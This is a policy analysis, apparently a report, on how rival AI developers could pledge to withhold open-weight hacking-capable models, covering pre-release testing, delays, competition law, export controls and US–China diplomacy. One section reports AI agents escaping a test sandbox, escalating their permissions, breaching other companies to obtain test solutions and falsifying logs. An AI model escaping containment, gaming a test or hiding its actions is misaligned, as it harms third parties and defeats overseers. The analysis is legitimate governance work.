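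Some safety research requires model weights, and AISI's own Model Transparency team uses them. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot also argues that open-weight models let more organisations find faults in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Hugging Face investigators who used GLM-5.2 would probably agree.

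A shortage of chips gives B another reason to publish. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those customers on their own chips.

These benefits are a good reason to set the threshold high. A limit on only the strongest hacking models would leave most open-weight releases unaffected, whereas a general ban would give up all the benefits to reduce a risk that comes from a few models.

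### Holding back before the weights are out

If A and B cannot control what happens to a copy, they should concentrate on the period before one exists. Until B publishes its model's weights, it can still change the model, delay the release or keep the model on servers it controls. A useful pledge would require B to announce a planned release, submit the model for testing and wait for the result. B could still publish without warning, but the testing would catch honest mistakes while B could correct them.

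Kimi K3 shows how such testing might work. Moonshot launched the hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint results on 23 July, including the finding that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot still published the weights, since no agreement made publication depend on the result. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Under the pledge, a neutral institute would need the weights themselves and enough time to test them. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release, so a month might be enough.

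A model that failed the test could stay hosted. That suits A's business much better than B's, because B may not have enough chips to serve everyone. The pledge could let B license the model to a few cloud companies that vetted their customers to the same standard. B would get extra capacity without publishing the weights, but it would depend on its partners' honesty and security. Both companies would also have to protect their weights from theft, which could undo the restraint even if neither broke the pledge.

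Developers can also remove the dangerous ability before release. Moonshot took hacking-related material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and practice tasks. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. The reduction was modest, and the model still did better than its predecessor. Someone with the weights and suitable training data might also restore some of the lost skill.

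Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If B followed this rule and the frontier included hosted models, B could publish a stronger hacking model each time A improved its own, even if A sold that model only to vetted customers. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, at least until an outsider passes it.

A and B could also agree to wait before publishing weights. Chinese developers already accept short delays. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the hosted model in late October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

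A delay is easier to sustain than a permanent ban. At δ = 0.9, B loses 18 if the pledge ends. If publishing a strong model would bring B adoption and reputation worth 24, B would break a permanent ban. If the pledge instead let B publish after four quarters and continued to cover later models, the delayed benefit would be worth 24 × 0.9⁴ = 15.7 today, so B would gain only 8.3 by publishing at once. Even if the model lost half its value during the year, the gain would be 16.1, which is still below 18.

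B would probably refuse to wait a year to publish a model that its competitors might match within months. It would lose far less from a delay of one quarter, which would add three months to the four to seven months that defenders have had so far. But if C published an equally strong model after one month, defenders would gain only that month.

Defenders have to be able to use the delay. B could give vetted security teams the model during that time, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, to search widely used software for flaws and send fixes to its maintainers. Even a well-used three-month delay would do little for organisations that install updates once a year, which would still be exposed when the weights came out.

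## Making the agreement lawful in each country

If B agrees to wait three months before publishing its weights, defenders gain time to fix flaws. But B has also agreed with a competitor to keep a product from customers. Competition law in the United States, the European Union and China can make that illegal, even when the companies have a good reason for it.

### Why a shared delay can be an illegal restriction of output

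Competitors who agree to sell less can usually charge more, because customers can't buy elsewhere. Lawyers call this a restriction of output, and it can involve quality as well as quantity. If two companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money than if the companies competed. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to fit anti-pollution devices before a common date, and the carmakers settled the case that year.

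The main American law on such agreements is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, describes two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects. The best-known example is price fixing, and another is a "naked" restriction of output, which has no purpose except to restrict. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it.

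Safety is a weaker defence than A and B might expect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Showing that the pledge would reduce the damage hackers do might therefore not be enough. A and B would have to show that it helps competition, perhaps because more businesses will buy AI services they can trust.

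A developer can lawfully withhold a model on its own, and can even copy a rival's caution as long as the two have no understanding between them. But mutual restraint requires one developer to hold back because the other does, and a court could treat that condition as evidence of an agreement. Arrangements for monitoring each other and retaliating would look just as bad, since cartels need them too.

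Customers who win a Sherman Act case receive three times their loss. Suppose 10 million Americans pay A $20 a month, and a court decides that the pledge made their subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. They have lost $120 million, so A and B owe $360 million. The customers could collect the full $360 million from B, even if B had hardly any American customers.

### What protection American law already gives

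The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss, $120 million in the example, if the companies notify the authorities within 90 days of signing. The act covers joint experiments, so A and B could probably use it for a shared test of hacking ability. It generally excludes agreements that restrict how participants market their own products or what other research they do, so it probably wouldn't cover a pledge to withhold models.

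Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review before they start. They describe their plan in writing, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. The answer does not bind private plaintiffs, and the department can change its position. The review can be quick if officials consider the matter urgent. In 2020 they promised to answer within seven days when companies wanted to work together against COVID-19.

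In a 2014 statement, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break that law. According to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, the statement covers technical material, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, as opposed to prices, customers or business plans. The statement does not settle whether AI companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Such guidance also cannot create an exemption that Congress has not enacted, although a court may find it persuasive.

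The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to AI Central's July 2026 commentary *The “Safety” Cartel*. They asked for views on new guidelines in February 2026 but had published none by the time of the commentary.

### Five dealings, from safest to riskiest

The table ranks what A and B might do together by legal risk in the United States. Mondaq's analysis supports the top and bottom of the ranking, but the order in between is a matter of judgement.

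| Dealing | Risk | Reason | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Low | It resembles the sharing that officials accepted in 2014 | Leave out customers, prices and future products |
| Common tests | Fairly low | Each company still decides what to release, but results can reveal its plans | Let an outside body run the tests and keep unreleased results secret |
| A common safety threshold | Moderate if advisory, higher if binding | It can keep a competitor's product off the market | Let an outside body set it, and apply it to anyone who wants to join |
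| A common release date | High | Customers lose the benefit of each company trying to be first | Tie any delay to each model's own test results |
| A joint cap on progress | Highest | It limits innovation directly | Ask governments to impose it |

American developers already share some information about attacks. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) mentioned a partnership between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the partnership specifically but said his division was monitoring such activity. B would have a further reason to dislike the partnership, since B might be one of the companies its members discuss.

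Whoever sets a common threshold can use it against a rival. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to attend a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be liable under competition law, even though the association was writing a safety code. A threshold of 60 on ExploitBench would raise the same suspicion, because it would cover the two American models and leave out the Chinese one.

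The pledge between A and B sets a binding common threshold. It restricts sales to unvetted customers, but both companies could still compete to build better models and win vetted customers. That makes it easier to defend than a cap on progress. A three-month wait before publishing weights is closer to a common release date, although each model's wait would start when it passed its own test.

Even vetting customers can lead to a complaint if it excludes competitors. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives its members exclusive access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central describes an argument that this arrangement could violate the Sherman Act. A and B could reduce the risk by publishing their criteria and letting rejected customers appeal.

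The agreement's wording also affects whether it is lawful. Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to slow down with an agreement to jointly fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it would not stop either company from releasing a dangerous model.

### The dispute over a waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called some forms of coordination on the pace of AI development "legally challenging". As part of a larger plan to slow development, he asked the US government to mediate between American developers or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

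OpenAI disagreed that an exemption was needed. Two days later, Altman wrote that the company would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin work, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks, and compared this to cooperation between airlines.

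Officials, past and present, were mostly sceptical of an exemption:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, found it suspicious that companies wanted regulation and an exemption at the same time. The combination, he said, "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. The Indian Express notes that he was giving his personal opinion.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was considering an update to the 2014 statement. Woodward offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, but said none had asked.
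- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products and that AI has no exemption from them.
- Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, argued that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. He also thought companies could make safe products without coordinating.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected on behalf of smaller developers. He argued that if AI is as consequential as its makers believe, a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write its rules under a waiver.

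The companies persisted, and by early October they had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). They are unlikely to get one from an administration whose president has called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax.

Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different things. Lehane and Kanter were defending talks about safety, which belong near the top of the table. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise finds more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. None of this shows that companies could lawfully agree to cap progress.

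Competition experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One of them, citing the engineers' case, doubted that officials could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition. If that is right, guidance could help A and B with tests and incident reports but could not make a binding pledge lawful.

### The cartel argument and the safety argument

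Critics see pacing as a way for the leading companies to protect their position. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) observes that if three fierce rivals in any other industry agreed on how fast to improve their products, people would call it a cartel. It credits Anthropic for letting in outside evaluators, which burdens the company itself, but points out that Amodei's other proposals would bind his competitors too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that large companies can afford heavy regulation more easily than new ones.

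Il Foglio also doubts that an agreement on pace is needed to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Companies could isolate their test environments properly, give AI agents fewer permissions and report incidents quickly, and courts could make negligent companies pay damages. A plaintiff challenging the agreement under the rule of reason could use the same point to show that a less restrictive measure would work.

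The safety argument is that competition keeps companies from taking enough care. Leading developers acknowledged in a joint statement in July that they faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A company that slows down alone loses customers to one that does not, and people who bought neither product may suffer the harm. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to make models safer.

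The cartel argument is stronger against a general slowdown than against A and B's pledge. Better isolation of test environments would not stop criminals from buying a hacking model, and if only one company vets its customers, it will lose some of them to a company that does not. But the argument still applies to who sets the threshold, because A and B would be tempted to choose one that hurts their competitors more than themselves. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, but it too accepts that companies need some way to hold safety talks.

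### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products and that this made subscriptions less valuable. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that the subscribers want to represent every individual in the United States who has bought a subscription since 12 September. They seek triple damages and a court order barring joint limits on development speed, computing power or release dates.

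Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own public statements. It contains no leaked emails or secret minutes. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance, and uses the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

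According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the subscribers object that the law does not let rivals agree privately that competing has become too risky. They do not dispute that AI is dangerous, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking the government for rules.

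An obvious weakness in the subscribers' case is that executives can publicly support an idea without promising each other to carry it out. The subscribers will also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. Amodei called Anthropic's later decision to delay its next training run voluntary and unilateral, though it might look like evidence of an agreement.

The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate its part of the case and move the dispute to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI's part. That ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

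The subscribers needed little evidence to start a case. If A announced that it would hold back its hacking model as long as B did, and B publicly accepted, a plaintiff would have clearer evidence than anything in the Buist complaint.

### Competition law in Europe and China

A and B both sell to European customers, so they would also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the agreement.

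Article 101 also has an exemption, with four conditions:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies still face competition for a substantial part of the products.

In a decision published in 2000, the Commission used this exemption to let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted both lower electricity bills and less pollution as benefits. This is the most encouraging precedent for A and B, because the manufacturers agreed on a common threshold and withdrew the products that failed it.

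A and B could argue that businesses that buy AI are also targets for hackers and so share the benefit. It would be harder to prove that the agreement is indispensable, since the Commission could ask why each company did not vet its customers alone. Companies now normally have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and a mistake can cost up to 10% of worldwide annual revenue.

China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or to restrict the development of new technology or products. It applies to conduct abroad that affects competition in China. The law exempts some agreements, including those that set common product standards or serve the public interest, but the companies must also prove that the agreement does not seriously restrict competition and that consumers benefit. Agreements that protect China's legitimate interests in foreign trade do not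 need this extra proof. That exemption might be the developers' easiest argument if Chinese officials supported the agreement.

Government support can also help a company in a foreign court, though slowly. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices and limiting exports. The manufacturers replied that Chinese law had required them to do so. A jury found against them in 2013, and they faced damages of about $147 million. In 2021, an appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of respect for Chinese law. An order from the Chinese government might therefore protect B in the United States better than a voluntary promise.

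### When export controls block the evidence

The evidence that would satisfy a competition authority, or the other company, may be illegal to send abroad. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Public information is generally exempt, so A could send B its public risk report, but A might need a licence to show a foreign inspector how its data centre works.

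The legal position can also change overnight. If A received an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, an inspector from Singapore could no longer test the model, even on A's own premises, and B would see only that the inspections had stopped.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Putting a licensed copy of B's model on a cloud company's servers in Virginia would therefore probably need approval, but letting a customer in Virginia use the model on B's servers in China would not.

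Technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. Chinese officials could thus learn of a restricted model's release before the weights were published, when they could still stop it. The commerce ministry said that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

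The draft would have mixed effects on the pledge. It would not cover B's hosted sales, so B would still need to promise to vet those customers. It could help enforce a promise not to publish strong weights, if officials were willing to refuse a licence. But B would also need permission to license its strongest model to a few foreign clouds that vetted their customers, even though this would be safer than putting the model on the internet.

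B might also need permission to send unreleased weights to a neutral institute abroad. Testing the weights in China would avoid exporting them, but the inspectors' notes could still contain restricted information.

A and B can reduce the problem by sending abroad only hashes of the weights and a result of pass, fail or "could not determine". The inspectors would still have to see the underlying evidence, so the companies should apply for any licences before they sign. If a government refused a licence after they signed, the other company could easily mistake the refusal for concealment.

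### Whether pending US bills would authorise coordination

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on advanced AI before it, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would introduce a regulator in the Commerce Department, government evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

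None of these measures would authorise competitors to agree on limits among themselves, but they could make a private agreement less necessary, because a company that obeys a government order has not conspired with a rival. Amodei has also been asking for legislation. His second essay on pacing lists five elements he wants in any effective AI law, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

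An older law, the Defense Production Act, does allow some coordination. Under section 708, the US government can arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and give them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials must supervise the agreement, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve its purpose. American developers could conceivably use section 708, but a US administration would struggle to present an agreement with a Chinese competitor as a defence measure.

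The safest legal route for A and B would be two separate government orders, each requiring one of the companies to vet buyers of its strongest hacking models. Each government could suspend its order if the other did. The companies would then have no agreement with each other that a court could find unlawful, but their governments would decide whether to retaliate.

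## Bringing in developers from rival countries

A third developer can undo A and B's restraint by publishing a similar model, whether A and B sign a contract or obey matching government orders. They therefore need more members, including some whose governments may think the plan is a trap. In September 2026, American companies publicly argued for slowing down, and Chinese officials criticised the argument within two days. The officials' reasons should affect whom A and B invite and what they ask for first.

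### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents were trying to raise their scores on a hacking test.

OpenAI was running the test, ExploitGym, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model that refused fewer requests than usual. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents found an unknown flaw in a piece of networking software, gave themselves wider permissions and reached a machine with internet access. They then concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents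 broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

OpenAI had not sold the unreleased model or published its weights. The attack began during internal use, which the pledge between A and B does not restrict. The Australian case shows that a developer's internal use can harm people in another country, so governments have a reason to want warnings from foreign developers even if they never agree on who may buy a model.

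### From a staff statement to Amodei's essay

That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, so that it could be slowed if necessary. They did not ask for a pause. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

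The signatories had different hopes for it. The Decoder quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the mechanism voluntarily before the government stepped in. All the signatories named in the article work for American-owned companies.

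Anthropic had made a more specific proposal on 4 June, when it became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the pause would depend on well-resourced developers in several countries stopping together, under the same conditions and with effective verification, so both the United States and China would have to take part. This is mutual restraint, although it covers far more than the pledge between A and B.

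By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expected slowdowns to come before any agreement. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023, he had thought calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

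He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

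Anthropic committed only to the step on evaluators. Amodei did not insist on a strict order for the steps and expected some to be much harder than others.

The heads of three rival developers endorsed the essay within nine hours. It was published at 10 a.m. Eastern time, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

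None of these replies committed a company to delay anything. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, people would know they were trying to capture their regulators or influence the election. Both companies later delayed some of their own work.

### How China answered

Amodei wanted China to cooperate, but he also wanted to keep it behind in AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supported restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, strengthening protection against model theft and acting against unauthorised distillation.

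Chinese state media focused on the restrictions. On 14 September, the state-owned newspaper China Daily called the American companies' statements "a coordinated play". It accused them of trying to slow China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The editorial compared the companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the same day that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI.

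Others doubted that the Americans meant it. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who predicted that no company would actually slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, so A and B should expect the objection even from people who have nothing against the United States.

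Yet Chinese officials worried about the same danger as Amodei. Also on 14 September, China's national standards body published an updated AI safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that the drafters found AI tending towards "recursive self-improvement", Amodei's term for AI that builds better AI, and warned that the technology might develop in ways people could not anticipate or control. Even the China Daily editorial supported cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone.

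Chinese developers had commercial reasons to carry on. NDTV Profit reports 16 releases in a single month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Moonshot had just raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion. Both companies had built their following by releasing models with open weights. A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the company's V4.1 models doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI would keep advanced AI open and affordable.

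One engineer does not speak for DeepSeek, but A could respond to this objection by agreeing that developers may still publish any model below the threshold, and that security teams in any country can apply for vetted access to the stronger ones. More evidence that hacking models are dangerous would not address the engineer's worries about who would control AI and what it would cost.

B would also have to consider its government's policy. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. A pledge never to publish strong models would conflict with that policy, but a three-month delay for a few hacking models probably would not.

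### Asking for restraint while restricting chips

Amodei's plan raises an obvious question: why would China hold back at the request of people who want to deny it chips?

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead, and that chip controls give them more time to be careful by lengthening it. Anthropic considers computing power the most important ingredient of advanced AI and wants democracies to keep their advantage in it. In his November essay, Amodei still wanted coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

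Chinese critics reply that a plan like this would mean accepting permanent second place. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher quoted by Qi, thinks Americans assume that any country that gets ahead will push the others down. Zhou also thinks the resulting restrictions split the global supply chain. After the leaders met again in November, the economist Cui Fan concluded that Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

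Some Western readers had similar doubts. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, but objects to opening an invitation with it. He would start with what both countries stand to lose.

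A call to slow down can look like a trick to the leader as well as to the follower. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September President Trump told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that "they" wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead.

Rivals have combined arms control with trade restrictions before. The United States and its allies embargoed exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the SALT negotiations. The Soviet Union could keep its promise to limit missile launchers without American computers, but B needs chips to keep a promise not to publish model weights. It would have to serve customers itself, and it cannot do that if it is short of chips.

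B earned 3 a quarter under the pledge and 1 without it, so at δ = 0.9 it would lose 18 if the pledge ended. Publishing a model would tempt B only if it brought in more than 18 extra. If a chip shortage reduced B's earnings under the pledge to 2 and changed nothing else, B would lose only 9 if the pledge ended, and a model that brought in more than 9 extra would be enough to tempt it.

Chip controls are therefore compatible with a pledge but make it harder for B to keep. Washington could reduce the conflict by letting B rent chips abroad solely to serve vetted customers, but it is tightening access instead. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers on 16 November, and that two Chinese ministries objected. A cannot change those rules, so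 its first promise should not depend on them.

### What companies and governments have already accepted

By December 2026 there were four arrangements that A and B might build on.

| Arrangement | Who has accepted it | What it binds them to | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek | Voluntary promises on testing, openness about risks and security | Whether a company publishes its risks; hardly how well it tested |
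| US–China incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments, but no companies | Talking about AI and setting up the channel | Whether they meet; not whether one of them conceals an incident |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet; the UK has proposed it | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No formal signatories; several American companies helped draft them | Nothing enforceable | Public conduct, against very broad wording |

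The Chinese commitments are the most useful for getting companies to join. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) finds that they closely resemble the promises that 16 developers, most of them Western, made in Seoul in May 2024. Both groups promised to test for severe threats, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for safety.

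The Chinese list has more detail on data security and on safety measures for open-source projects. The Seoul list focuses on red lines, meaning risks so serious that a company must decide in advance what to do if a model reaches them. A and B's threshold is a red line, so B could not cite the Chinese commitments as proof that it had already agreed to it.

A promise without penalties can still matter in China. The institute that announced the commitments belongs to the industry ministry, which also guides the alliance of companies that led the work. Singer notes that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. These voluntary commitments may therefore become legal duties, which would make B's promises more credible but leave B less free to negotiate.

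After a summit in Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced on 25 and 26 September that they had agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name.

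Someone still had to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report such events, and the two would then have to agree how serious an event must be before one warns the other. California already receives incident reports from large developers but keeps them confidential, and the channel could carry the most serious reports to China.

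The November round produced little that anyone can check. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

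The channel might also fail when the countries need it most. China suspended an earlier hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. In November 2023 they agreed to restore it, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that they made little use of it. A and B should have their own way to reach each other, because a dispute over Taiwan could cut off the official channel while an AI agent was still attacking a hospital.

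The Manchester Compact might eventually bring in more countries. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants world leaders to agree on it at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's aims: people would stay in control of AI, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public would benefit.

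Both the United States and China belong to the G20, which makes the compact more promising than a European agreement. But Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Xi has promoted a rival project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. He proposed it in 2025, and Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai (Dawn, *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). AISI plans to propose technical standards for discussion, and A and B could use those standards for their common test without waiting for a treaty.

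King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. They came out of confidential discussions that followed a September meeting at his Scottish estate. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) mentions representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at the launch, but no Chinese developer. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that ran the discussions, did not intend to prescribe a regulatory system.

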